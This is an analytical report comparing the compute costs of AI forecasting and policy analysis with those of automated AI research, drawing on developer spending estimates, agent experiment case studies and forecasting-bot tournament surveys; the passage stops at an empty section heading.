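# How much compute AI forecasting and policy analysis need compared with automated AI research

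## The two kinds of work and how to compare their costs

AI systems now do two kinds of intellectual work that until recently only people did. The first, epistemic work, covers forecasting, strategic analysis and policy analysis. It produces better-founded judgements, such as a probability that a ceasefire will last the year, or a memo on how an export rule would affect chip prices. The second is automated AI research, in which AI systems design, code, run and interpret the experiments that lead to better AI. Both run on the same specialised chips, which are scarce. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, reports in its running list of findings, *Our latest work*, that demand for these chips still exceeded supply in November 2026. This report compares how much of their processing capacity, or compute, each kind of work needs.

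The question comes from a practical proposal in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, a paper by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) for the research group Forethought. They argue that certain AI applications, including forecasting tools, automated negotiation and automated AI safety research, would help humanity survive the dangers of rapid AI progress. One way they suggest to bring these applications forward is to influence how compute is allocated. They expect that once AI does most research and development, an application's rate of improvement will depend on how much compute it gets, and changing research priorities will become as easy as shifting compute spending. They therefore recommend that advocates persuade company leaders and governments beforehand, so that protective applications are among the first to get large amounts of automated research. A lead of a few months could be enough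 if it means a protective capability arrives before the dangerous one it is meant to counter.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt do not estimate how much compute AI forecasting and policy analysis would need. Their proposal requires compute both to improve the tools and to run them. Improving a forecasting tool is itself AI research and requires experiments. Running the finished tool takes additional compute, and they note that using more at this stage may also give better results. Supporters of this work will hardly need to lobby for chips if good analysis takes very little compute to run, but they will have to argue for every allocation if it takes a noticeable part of a large developer's capacity.

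Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) discuss the objection that automation might make today's investments trivially easy to replicate later, when costs have fallen. How much weight this objection deserves also depends on cost. The appendices reply that markets may need a year or two to catch up, and that a tool built early may be available when it matters most.

### Tokens, agents and experiments

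A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a word or part of one. The investment firm BOND, citing OpenAI, equates 100 tokens with about 75 words. Developers usually quote prices per million tokens and charge more for text the model produces than for text the customer sends. Training creates the model, and inference is the use of the finished model to produce output. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but inference costs money at every use, a difference that matters in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Du (2026) points out in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that a purchased token disappears in use and can't be stored or resold, so a government that needs ten times its normal amount of analysis during a crisis needs the chips to produce it that week.

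A simple chatbot query is a single exchange of question and answer. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as search or code and running again after each result. Quartz (2026) reports a study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab in which agentic coding used 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary code reasoning and chat. That ratio is for programming and may not carry over to forecasting. But "an AI forecast" can mean either a paragraph from a chatbot or several hours of reading by an agent, which use very different amounts of compute.

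AI research also requires compute for experiments. An agent can write the code for a new training method in minutes, but somebody has to train models with it and test them to learn whether it works. This experiment compute is in addition to the compute used for the agent's own inference. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concluded from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to serving customers or to the training runs for finished models. A single forecast needs no experiment compute because events eventually show whether it was good, though developing a forecasting system can require it.

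Since chips differ in power, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, multiples of the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. For example, according to Epoch AI's list, the chipmaker Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPU processors in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 per chip. Dollars and chip-hours are the other common units.

### The cost identity

One formula covers both kinds of work:

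yearly cost = tasks per year × (tokens per attempt × price per token × attempts + experiment compute per task)

Investment analysts use a similar formula. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) defines the cost of a completed task as the cost of its input and output tokens, each at its own price, multiplied by the expected number of attempts. The formula above uses one average token price and adds a term for experiments. It is true by definition, so it can't be used to make predictions, but it shows which number a total depends on.

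In automated research, "attempts" are an agent's retries after a failure, or parallel runs by several agents from which somebody keeps the best result. In forecasting, they are separate answers to the same question, which a program combines into one ensemble forecast. The numbers in the following table are round and invented, only to show the arithmetic.

| | AI research task | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
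| Tokens per attempt | 20 million | 100,000 |
| Price per million tokens | $2 | $2 |
| Attempts | 3 | 10 |
| Inference per task | $120 | $2 |
| Experiment compute per task | 200 chip-hours at $3, so $600 | none |
| Cost per task | $720 | $2 |
| Tasks per year | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Yearly cost | $720,000 | $20,000 |

A research agent uses 20 million tokens per attempt, which costs $40, so inference for three attempts costs $120. The experiments add $600, five-sixths of the total. A forecast costs 20 cents per attempt, or $2 for an ensemble of ten. One research task therefore costs as much as 360 ensemble forecasts, and even with ten of these forecasts for every research task, forecasting costs less than 3% as much as research.

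Changing two assumptions about how thoroughly to forecast is enough to reverse this result. If each forecast came from an ensemble of 50 agents that each read widely and used 5 million tokens, the cost per forecast would rise from $2 to $500. At that rate, 10,000 forecasts would cost $5 million, about seven times the research budget.

Cheaper tokens have the opposite effect. If the token price falls to a tenth while a chip-hour still costs $3, the original $2 forecast drops to 20 cents, but the research task only drops from $720 to $612, because most of its cost is not for tokens. The ratio between them rises from 360 to about 3,000. A given amount of computation also gets cheaper in chip-hours, so this example overstates the increase, but the ratio would probably still rise.

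Putting real figures into the formula is harder than the arithmetic suggests, mostly because of what prices do and do not measure.

### List price and true cost

The list price, which is what a developer charges outside customers per token, is the easiest price to find, but it can be far from what the developer pays to produce a token. The engineer Goedecke estimates that serving a model costs about $1 per million tokens, compared with a list price of $4.50 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. This comparison is loose because OpenAI does not disclose the size of its models. Goedecke considers claimed profit margins of 70% or 80% extremely plausible. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has claimed a margin of a bit over 80% on its R1 model, which would make the price about five times the cost.

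Company-wide margins look much worse. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) puts Anthropic's at minus 94% in 2024 and about plus 40% in 2025. Taken literally, these figures mean the company spent $1.94 for each dollar of revenue in 2024 and about 60 cents in 2025. They probably cover subscriptions as well as tokens sold at list price, so the margin on the tokens alone could still be healthy. But they vary too much for any fixed discount to convert prices into costs.

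Du argues that reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, have high prices because of market power, not cost. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its o1 model, and DeepSeek then entered with R1 at $0.55. This is good evidence that reasoning need not be expensive, but weaker evidence that market power explains o1's price, because o1 may have cost more to run than R1. Du also describes how DeepSeek's design cuts computation 18-fold by activating only 37 billion of a model's 671 billion parameters for each token.

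The price of open-weight models is a better guide to cost. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable chips can sell access to the models. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) expect competition to keep those prices near the cost of the chips.

The right price to use in the formula depends on who is paying. For a ministry or a think tank, the list price is a fair starting point. Willison, in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, notes that by April 2026 even enterprise customers of Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents were paying the listed rates. The average price customers pay per token also depends on their mix of models and of input and output. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports data from the spending platform Ramp that put the effective price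 for American businesses at 68 cents per million tokens in September, down from $1.15 in March. A developer's own researchers don't pay list prices, so their usage valued at those prices is a poor measure of what the company actually spends.

### Cheap capability, expensive frontier

The price of a fixed level of AI ability is falling fast. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) measures the cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks, or standard tests, in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen about 47% per quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold per year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna did as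 well for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok 2026) puts this fall at roughly 725-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold per year, using prices from April 2024 onwards. But they also found that the cost of running a benchmark, regardless of how well the model performed, had stayed flat or risen because newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

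The two findings are consistent, given how new models are priced. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of price indices for AI, finds that each new model launches at a price close to those of the models it surpasses. A customer who always buys the best model therefore keeps paying about the same for better quality, while a customer content with last year's quality pays much less. Du's data show the same split between economy models, whose prices halved about every 1.1 years, though with a lot of scatter, and flagship models, whose prices followed no steady downward trend. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% but that of its mid-tier model, Terra, by only 20%.

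The future cost of forecasting depends heavily on whether last year's model is good enough for it. Many businesses seem to have decided that it is for their own purposes. In Roytburg's account, the share of usage going to frontier models fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Such models may be less adequate for analysis. Epoch AI's essay on inference costs warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and to be more brittle elsewhere, so part of the measured fall in inference costs may be an artefact. That brittleness is likely to show on questions about unprecedented events, which are often the ones a government most wants answered.

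Buyers may also no longer be getting the whole benefit. *The Price of Intelligence* tracks a quality-adjusted price per completed task as well as per token, and the per-task index did not fall from January to July 2026. Some of the disagreement may arise because Roodman's figure describes the cheapest way to reach a score, which is not what the average buyer purchases.

A cost estimate for analysis needs a date and a named AI model. The Epoch AI essay gives a hypothetical example in which rebuilding the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it. At the fastest decline in the essay, the same job costs $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. A minister who has to decide next month can't wait two years to save 99% of the money.

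### Small shares of a large total

Epoch AI's list puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. The hypothetical forecasting programme in the table, at $20,000 a year, is one two-millionth of that. Almost any analysis budget looks negligible on this scale, so this comparison is not enough by itself.

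One per cent of $40 billion is still $400 million. At the table's invented rate of $3 per chip-hour, that would run about 15,000 chips for a year. If a team inside the company asked for those chips, they would have to come from other teams, because the company can't add more quickly. Their opportunity cost is the value of their best other use, which may be well above $3 per chip-hour if that use is AI research. An outside institute is limited by its own budget, and even $4 million could be a large part of it.

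## What automated AI research consumes

AI research is a loop in which a researcher has an idea, writes code to test it, runs the code on chips and interprets the result, which usually suggests the next idea. An agent doing this work uses tokens to come up with the idea, write the code and analyze the result. Running the code uses experiment compute, usually far more than the compute needed to generate the tokens.

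### Where the tokens go

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's research organisation uses agents. It sorted the agents' tokens using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. In January 2026 the largest category was code for research and infrastructure, which belongs to the building phase. By August every category had grown, and agents were also giving much more technical help and watching more training runs. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the tokens they produced.

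People therefore still make most of the decisions, and OpenAI's agent bills leave out most of the cost of making them. An agent that chose its own research directions would use tokens to do so. It might need few, since a plan is short compared with the code that carries it out, but it could need many if choosing well takes long deliberation over many past results.

Some experiments consist mostly of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well, so the training is heavy on inference, as Denain and Wu (2026) note in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Teams also use models to write synthetic training data for other models. The tokens generated in both cases count as experiment compute, because they are part of the experiment rather than the researcher's own work.

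The number of attempts an agent needs depends on the step. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference software. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an agent would need on average about 1.3 attempts for a check and four for a coding task. In practice, failures tend to repeat because their cause remains, and a person often has to intervene. OpenAI found in September that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

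The agents' unaided success rate on tasks that take a human two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On the same simple assumption, this cuts the expected number of attempts per finished task from 4.3 to 2.2, which also reduces the tokens used. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated over those months, so part of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable ones.

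### Two overnight projects

SkyPilot is an open-source tool for launching jobs on rented chips. In 2026 its developers used it for a small project and published the costs. They started from autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a coding agent improves the training script of a small language model. The agent edits the script, trains the model for five minutes, checks how well the model predicts text it has not seen, and keeps the change if the score improves. The agent normally has one GPU, the usual kind of AI chip, and tries one change at a time. SkyPilot's developers gave the agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, 16 GPUs for eight hours.

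The agent submitted about 910 experiments, of which about 700 gave valid results, and improved the score by 2.9%. Running thirteen H100s cost about $200, running three slightly faster H200s cost about $60, and model fees were about $9. Compute for the experiments cost about 29 times as much as inference. Each experiment used about 29 cents of GPU time and one cent of inference.

The agent takes about 30 seconds to edit the script and another 30 to read the result and plan the next change. With one GPU, it waits for the five minutes in between. With 16, it can test a dozen variants at once, and it reached its best score in about eight hours, compared with an estimated 72 hours on one. But running 16 GPUs for eight hours uses 128 chip-hours, 78% more than the single-GPU estimate, though the agent's tokens still cost almost nothing.

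Most of that chip time produced little improvement. The first 200 experiments, which cost about $60 at the average rate, produced three-quarters of the total gain. The last 200 or so produced almost none, and SkyPilot's developers concluded that further gains would need new ideas for the model's design or longer training runs.

The main reason to doubt that this bill represents frontier research is that frontier runs last longer. A five-minute run on a tiny model is useful only if it predicts the results of a long run on a large one. In SkyPilot's test, the H200s fitted about 9% more training steps into the five minutes, which was enough to change some of the rankings. One setting that sometimes won on the H100s consistently lost on the H200s. Deeper models crashed or did worse because they had too few training steps, so their results are weak evidence of how they would do after weeks of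 training.

A developer preparing a large model therefore has to test promising ideas again at larger sizes. Each increase in size multiplies the chip time, while the agent does about the same amount of editing and reading, so the ratio could rise far above 29 to 1. But other people have already found the easy improvements to frontier models, so an agent may have to reason for much longer before it has an idea worth testing, which would lower the ratio.

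The cloud company Modal ran a similar project in which some of the experiments were larger. It had Claude Code work on Parameter Golf, an OpenAI challenge to build the best language model that fits into 16 megabytes. Over 15 hours, the agent ran 113 experiments and used 238 GPU-hours, or 2.1 per experiment. That is 15 times the average of 0.14 GPU-hours per experiment for SkyPilot's agent.

The difference came mostly from testing at full scale. Modal's agent first ran 68 exploratory experiments on single GPUs, which took only about 14 GPU-hours in total. It then ran the five best configurations on eight GPUs each, and later rounds also used eight GPUs per experiment. At SkyPilot's price of about $2 per H100-hour, the whole project would have cost a little under $500 in chip time.

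A single mistake used about a quarter of the total. The step that compresses the finished model ran on a CPU and took more than 45 minutes. The agent kept raising the time limit, eventually to two hours, but every run still timed out. After five and a half hours and more than 60 GPU-hours, it rewrote the step to run on a GPU, and the next experiment finished in 52 minutes.

In the cost formula, failed attempts increase only the token bill, but here they also used chip time. A model with better judgement could therefore save money overall even if its tokens cost several times as much. SkyPilot and Modal were also promoting their own products with runs that worked, so a useful result probably costs more typically than it did for them.

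### What a 1% improvement costs

It is hard to tell from the number of experiments whether they were worth running. In July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a measure that puts tokens, chip time and human wages on one scale. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people would on smaller budgets, but it runs out of useful ideas sooner, so people do better on larger ones.

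METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes in April 2026. METR interviewed two of them, used an AI model's estimates of the work behind each entry, and concluded that a further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

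Each agent then got up to $10,000 for tokens and chips over five days. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizon was zero. The newest models in the test had horizons of $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8. But their improvements were about 1% and 1.5%, and the contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50% to 60% of those gains.

These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs them $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. The breakdown of the agents' spending is more useful for comparing compute, because it does not depend on estimates of human hours.

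Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so they cost about 2 to 9 times as much as inference. METR thinks its set-up wasted GPUs, since every agent had 32 of them for the whole run. Renting that many for five days at $2 an hour each would cost about $7,700, or 77% of the full budget, regardless of how well the agent used them. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them small changes to the same few settings.

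Costs were split very differently for human contestants. The two METR interviewed had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs and had set 25 records between them, which comes to about $280 per record. They put in around 24 hours of work on each of the records they discussed in detail, worth $3,600 at the wage METR used. GPUs therefore made up about 7% of the cost, and one of the two said a lack of ideas had held them back more than a lack of compute.

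This contrast suggests that automation increases the experiment compute used per useful result. A person whose time costs $150 an hour has good reason to think before running an experiment, and many contestants work mainly on a single GPU. An agent that can produce another idea for a few cents has much less reason to limit its experiments, unless someone makes it account for the cost of compute. A better set-up would reduce the waste, though how far more thinking can replace experiments is disputed.

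Checking a speedrun result also takes unusually little compute, because a training run lasts less than two minutes. METR warns that a developer may have to spend millions of dollars to see how a new method for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, affects a frontier model. Research on inference or on later stages of training is often cheaper to test. If one decisive test costs $1 million, an agent that spends $2,000 on tokens to prepare it adds only 0.2% to the cost.

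### A whole developer's research budget

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports on documents the company showed investors. The estimate was about $5 billion for research and development and $1.8 billion for inference, or nearly $7 billion in all. The $5 billion consists of $3 billion for training and an estimated $2 billion for research. OpenAI spread the research spending over several years in its accounts and recorded only $1 billion of it for 2024, so Epoch AI assumed a two-year period and doubled the figure.

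OpenAI spent only about $500 million on the final training runs of the models it released, most of it on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The midpoints of those ranges imply a cost of about $400 million. The other $4.5 billion of OpenAI's research and development spending paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. These figures are approximate because the investor documents relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024. But even if the research and development total had been $4 billion rather than $5 billion, the final runs would have been only an eighth of it.

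To check whether OpenAI was a special case, Denain and Wu looked at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their research compute when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. They estimated the cost of the companies' final training runs from what was known about their models.

| Developer | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
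|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

A developer that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what has already worked for them. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final training runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share does not. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, that share would fall to about 12%. Either way, the two companies had less than a twentieth of OpenAI's research budget and still spent more than three-quarters of their own budgets on work other than final training runs.

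Denain and Wu point out that a share of spending differs from a share of computation. Chips sit idle more often during research, while jobs fail or someone looks for a bug, so a dollar spent on experiments probably buys less computation than a dollar spent on a final run. Money is still the better measure for comparing research with forecasting, because nobody else can use a chip that a research team has reserved, even when it is idle.

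By 2025 customers were taking a larger share of the compute. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference that year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), whereas research had taken nearly three-quarters of the 2024 spending. Research compute still grew, because OpenAI's total capacity rose from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to about 1.7 million a year later, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. Half of that capacity, about 850,000 H100-equivalents, could supply the chip-hours for SkyPilot's entire project in about half a second.

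No comparable breakdown exists for 2026, only totals. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for the year, roughly three times its 2025 budget, which suggests that it spent around $8 billion on research compute in 2025, about half the total. If OpenAI still divides its compute evenly between research and customers, its research would use about $25 billion worth in 2026, though the figure could be much lower if customers' share has kept growing. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing even faster, fourfold a year against threefold at OpenAI.

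### The agents' own bill

At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent use, used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at list prices, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. The Rundown AI, citing OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, reports that the median had reached $2,400 in October. Udinmwen puts top researchers' daily bills at up to $23,000.

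Going from $600 to $2,400 in about two months means doubling roughly every month. Emberson found the same rate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* by fitting a curve to the company's data. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so the median is not what a typical scientist spends. A scientist who runs agents all day could easily spend several times as much.

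METR's assumed wage for a junior researcher comes to $1,200 for an eight-hour day, half the median agent bill in October. OpenAI's staff seem to value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 employees, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. Even so, researchers complained in interviews about the agents' poor research judgement.

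The agents' working hours grew more slowly than their cost. In mid-August OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and by October the average was 5.7 per researcher. That is less than double, while the median bill quadrupled. An hour of agent work may have become more expensive, for instance because researchers switched to larger models. Or moderate users may have been catching up with heavy ones, which would raise the median faster than the average. OpenAI reports that in June the top 1% of its internal users were already regularly running more than 60 hours of agent work a day, using many agents in parallel.

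Agents have taken on much more of the research at Anthropic this year, as they have at OpenAI. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so the increase is more reliable than the exact percentage.

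### Is inference catching up with experiments?

Two predictions describe how a developer might divide its compute once agents do most of the research. A participant in an online discussion expected spending on experiments to be at least five times spending on inference, and possibly much more. This person calculated that giving each researcher 2,000 GPUs, at $2 an hour per GPU, would cost $35 million a year per researcher, far more than the tokens. In the compute forecast published with the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025, a leading developer uses 35% of its compute for experiments and 6% for running research agents by late 2027, a ratio of about 6 to 1.

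Working out the same ratio for OpenAI in October 2026 requires some guesses. One is that its research compute, including the agents, costs $25 billion a year. Another is that the average agent bill is five times the median, which gives $12,000 a day per researcher, or $3 million over 250 working days. The average must be far above the median, because in August the top tenth started at more than 11 times the median. A lognormal curve, a standard way to describe such lopsided data, would put the average at about six times the median, so five is a slightly more cautious guess. The table shows the result for a research organisation of 1,000 or 2,000 people, both assumed figures.

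| | 1,000 researchers | 2,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' inference per year at list price | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| Other research compute to agents' inference | 7 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Agents' inference per year at half of list price | $1.5 billion | $3 billion |
| Other research compute to agents' inference | 16 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| Agents' inference per year at a fifth of list price | $0.6 billion | $1.2 billion |
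| Other research compute to agents' inference | 41 to 1 | 20 to 1 |

The list-price rows overstate the agents' share, because list prices include a profit margin and the $25 billion is what OpenAI pays for chips. The middle rows assume a margin of about 50% on inference, which Epoch AI considered plausible for OpenAI in 2024, and the last rows use the higher margin that DeepSeek claimed. With either margin, OpenAI's spending on experiments and other research was still a larger multiple of the agents' cost than AI 2027 expected for late 2027, though only slightly larger if the margin is 50% and the organisation has 2,000 people.

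The same correction applies to the small projects, whose ratios also compare the cost of rented chips with the list price of tokens. If Anthropic's own cost is a fifth of its list price, the ratio rises from 29 to about 140 in SkyPilot's project and to between 12 and 45 in METR's runs. The range for METR's runs overlaps with the estimate for OpenAI, but both rest on so many assumptions that the overlap is weak evidence.

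The ratio is nevertheless falling quickly as spending on agents grows. At a fifth of list price, the August median of $600 would have given a ratio between about 80 to 1 and 170 to 1, four times the October figures. If spending doubled every month from October and the research budget stayed the same, the ratio would reach about 4 to 1 after two months with 2,000 researchers, or three months with 1,000. After another two months, the agents would be using three-quarters of all research compute.

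Growth at that pace can't last long. OpenAI's compute spending triples in a year, or about 10% a month, so agents that double their use every month must soon take chips from experiments or customers. Researchers would presumably resist well before the agents had no chips left for testing their ideas. Cheaper tokens could ease the shortage for a while. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year while general computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so newer chips can run more agents per unit of raw computing power.

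More agents also create more demand for experiments. In August 2026, experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. The number rose along with agent use, but the company also had much more compute by then. Chips that one research project gives up are soon used for something else. When OpenAI restricted work on its strongest model that month, other models took up most of the freed capacity within a week.

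Research compute per person is therefore likely to stay very high whichever way the ratio moves. At $25 billion a year, it comes to $25 million per researcher if there are 1,000 researchers, or $12.5 million if there are 2,000. The agents' tokens made up about $600,000 of this per-researcher spending in October, at a fifth of list price.

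## What an AI forecast costs and what extra spending buys

The median OpenAI researcher's daily agent bill in October was $2,400, which would pay for about 3,800 forecasts from the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), one of the more accurate forecasting systems of 2026. BLF investigates every question five times. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes the system in enough detail to show what the money is spent on.

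### One question through the system

The question was whether the reference site WorldAtlas.com would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025. President Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed that January. BLF ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the question as an agent for up to ten steps. At each step the model could search the web, open a page or submit its forecast. It also updated what Murphy calls a belief state, consisting of a current probability, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open.

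In one run, the model initially put the chance that WorldAtlas would adopt the new name in time at 50%, then cut it to 5% after its first search because attempts to rename places usually fail. It raised the forecast to 65% after reading about the president's order and finding that Google Maps had changed its label. The next seven steps did not change the forecast. Just before submitting, the model lowered it to 28%, reasoning that WorldAtlas uses static map images that somebody has to edit by hand. The other four runs did not consider this. The average of all five forecasts was 57%, and WorldAtlas did not make the change in time.

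The agent uses most of its tokens on reading. Each search step returns about 7,600 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens, and the agent sends its whole history to the model again at every step. A five-step run therefore reads about 20,000 tokens of search results, counting repeats, and a ten-step run reads about 90,000. Google charges about a quarter of the normal rate for repeated text. BLF also saves long pages to files and has a cheaper model summarise the ones the agent picks. Output tokens cost six times as much as input tokens, but the agent writes little.

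Murphy puts the cost of running 400 questions five times each at about $250. That is 12.5 cents per run and 63 cents per question, about a third of the $2 assumed in the earlier worked example. Each run used 25,000 to 50,000 tokens on average, and each question took one to eight minutes.

The last two steps, combining the five probabilities (usually by averaging them) and calibration, cost almost nothing. Calibration can correct errors that a system makes consistently, which running the model again will not remove. A common method, Platt scaling, converts each probability to log-odds, multiplies it by one constant and adds another, with both constants fitted to questions whose answers are known. Such errors are common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports that three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage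 points on average.

### From under a cent to over a dollar

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review, lists incomplete reporting of inference costs among the field's recurring problems. The highest cost in the following table is more than 400 times the lowest.

| Forecasting system | Cost per question |
|---|---|
| Hobbyist's bot after cost-cutting | $0.004 |
| Agents in the Foresight Arena benchmark | $0.003 to $0.04 |
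| The hobbyist's template bot, unmodified | $0.109 |
| Lower half of prize-winning Metaculus bots, autumn 2025 | about $0.50 |
| BLF, five runs | about $0.63 |
| Top 15 prize-winning Metaculus bots, autumn 2025 | about $1.40 |

The first and third rows come from *Deploying a Forecasting Bot*, by a competitor in the AI tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The builder was paying for the models privately and wanted to test many designs, so they cut the cost of a 500-question test from about $55 to $2 by using cheaper models, fewer tokens and simpler reasoning. They expected this to reduce accuracy but had not yet measured by how much.

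The *Foresight Arena* (2026) figures are model fees for a round of about seven prediction-market questions, divided by seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the cheapest model and Claude Opus 4 the most expensive. The two Metaculus rows are based on bot makers' reports of their own spending.

### Do bigger spenders forecast better?

The prize-winners' costs come from a survey of bot makers that Metaculus runs after each tournament. The autumn 2025 results suggested that spending helps. Winners made about 28 model calls per question and the others about seven, and the best winners spent nearly three times as much as the rest. Several respondents said they regretted trying to save money by making fewer forecasts per question.

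The spring 2026 survey gave much weaker support. Of the 58 bot makers who answered, 48 had entered the main tournament, in which 180 bots competed. Metaculus compared their answers with each bot's average peer score, which measures how much better a bot forecast than its competitors on the same questions. Among the 42 bots that had forecast at least 100 questions, the score correlated with cost per question at r = 0.17 and with model calls per question at r = 0.20.

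Neither result was statistically significant, and no other result was significant after correction for having tested 33 features. The strongest correlation was for using GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast (0.42), followed by looking up similar questions or markets (0.34) and web scraping (0.33). Bots built mainly around finding information did somewhat better than those built around reasoning, but this could also be chance.

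| Feature | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of research sources | r = 0.42 | r = 0.19 |
| Combining several forecasts | 86% of winners did it | r = −0.19 |
| Capping extreme probabilities | r = 0.48 among winners | r = −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates | r = 0.38 among winners | r = 0.02 |
| Hours spent on development | r = 0.08 | r = 0.32 |

The two surveys disagree on almost every feature in this table, as one would expect from noise with only about 40 bots in each. The spring data are compatible with a correlation for cost anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.46. Even the drop from 0.42 to 0.19 for research sources could easily be chance. Winners were also overrepresented in the spring survey because they had to answer it to collect their prizes. They made up 62% of the respondents analysed, compared with 28% of all participants.

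Cost per question may also reflect model quality. A builder who pays more per question has often chosen a more expensive model, and a better model improves forecasts regardless of how many times the bot calls it. Experiments in which one builder changes one thing at a time are more informative.

In *Helpful vs. Harmful Complexity for Forecasting*, a bot builder tested several forecasting bot designs on 30 questions. Using three web researchers instead of one made no detectable difference, even when they were models from three companies. Averaging five forecasts helped slightly. A single call to the small model used in the full system, with web search on, did better than the full system, and a single call to the stronger GPT-5.1 did best. The builder scored the designs by how closely they matched the Metaculus community's human forecasts, which penalises a bot for being right when the crowd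 is wrong. With only 30 questions, the test could also have missed small benefits.

Results from Metaculus's tournament in the second quarter of 2025 fit this pattern. Metaculus's own simple bots ran one search, used a prompt of about 30 lines and combined five answers. One of them, using OpenAI's o3, came second. The winner was more elaborate. Its agent took six or seven steps to write separate reports on historical rates and on the specifics of the case, and then three different models made five forecasts between them. OpenAI's o1 forecast better on its high setting, which makes it reason for longer, but o3 forecast worse.

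A bot's design can still raise its score substantially. In autumn 2025, the top five bots beat simple bots using the same models by 5 to 11 points per question. New models were adding about 0.9 points a month, so the better designs added roughly as much as six to twelve months of model progress.

### What BLF's components added

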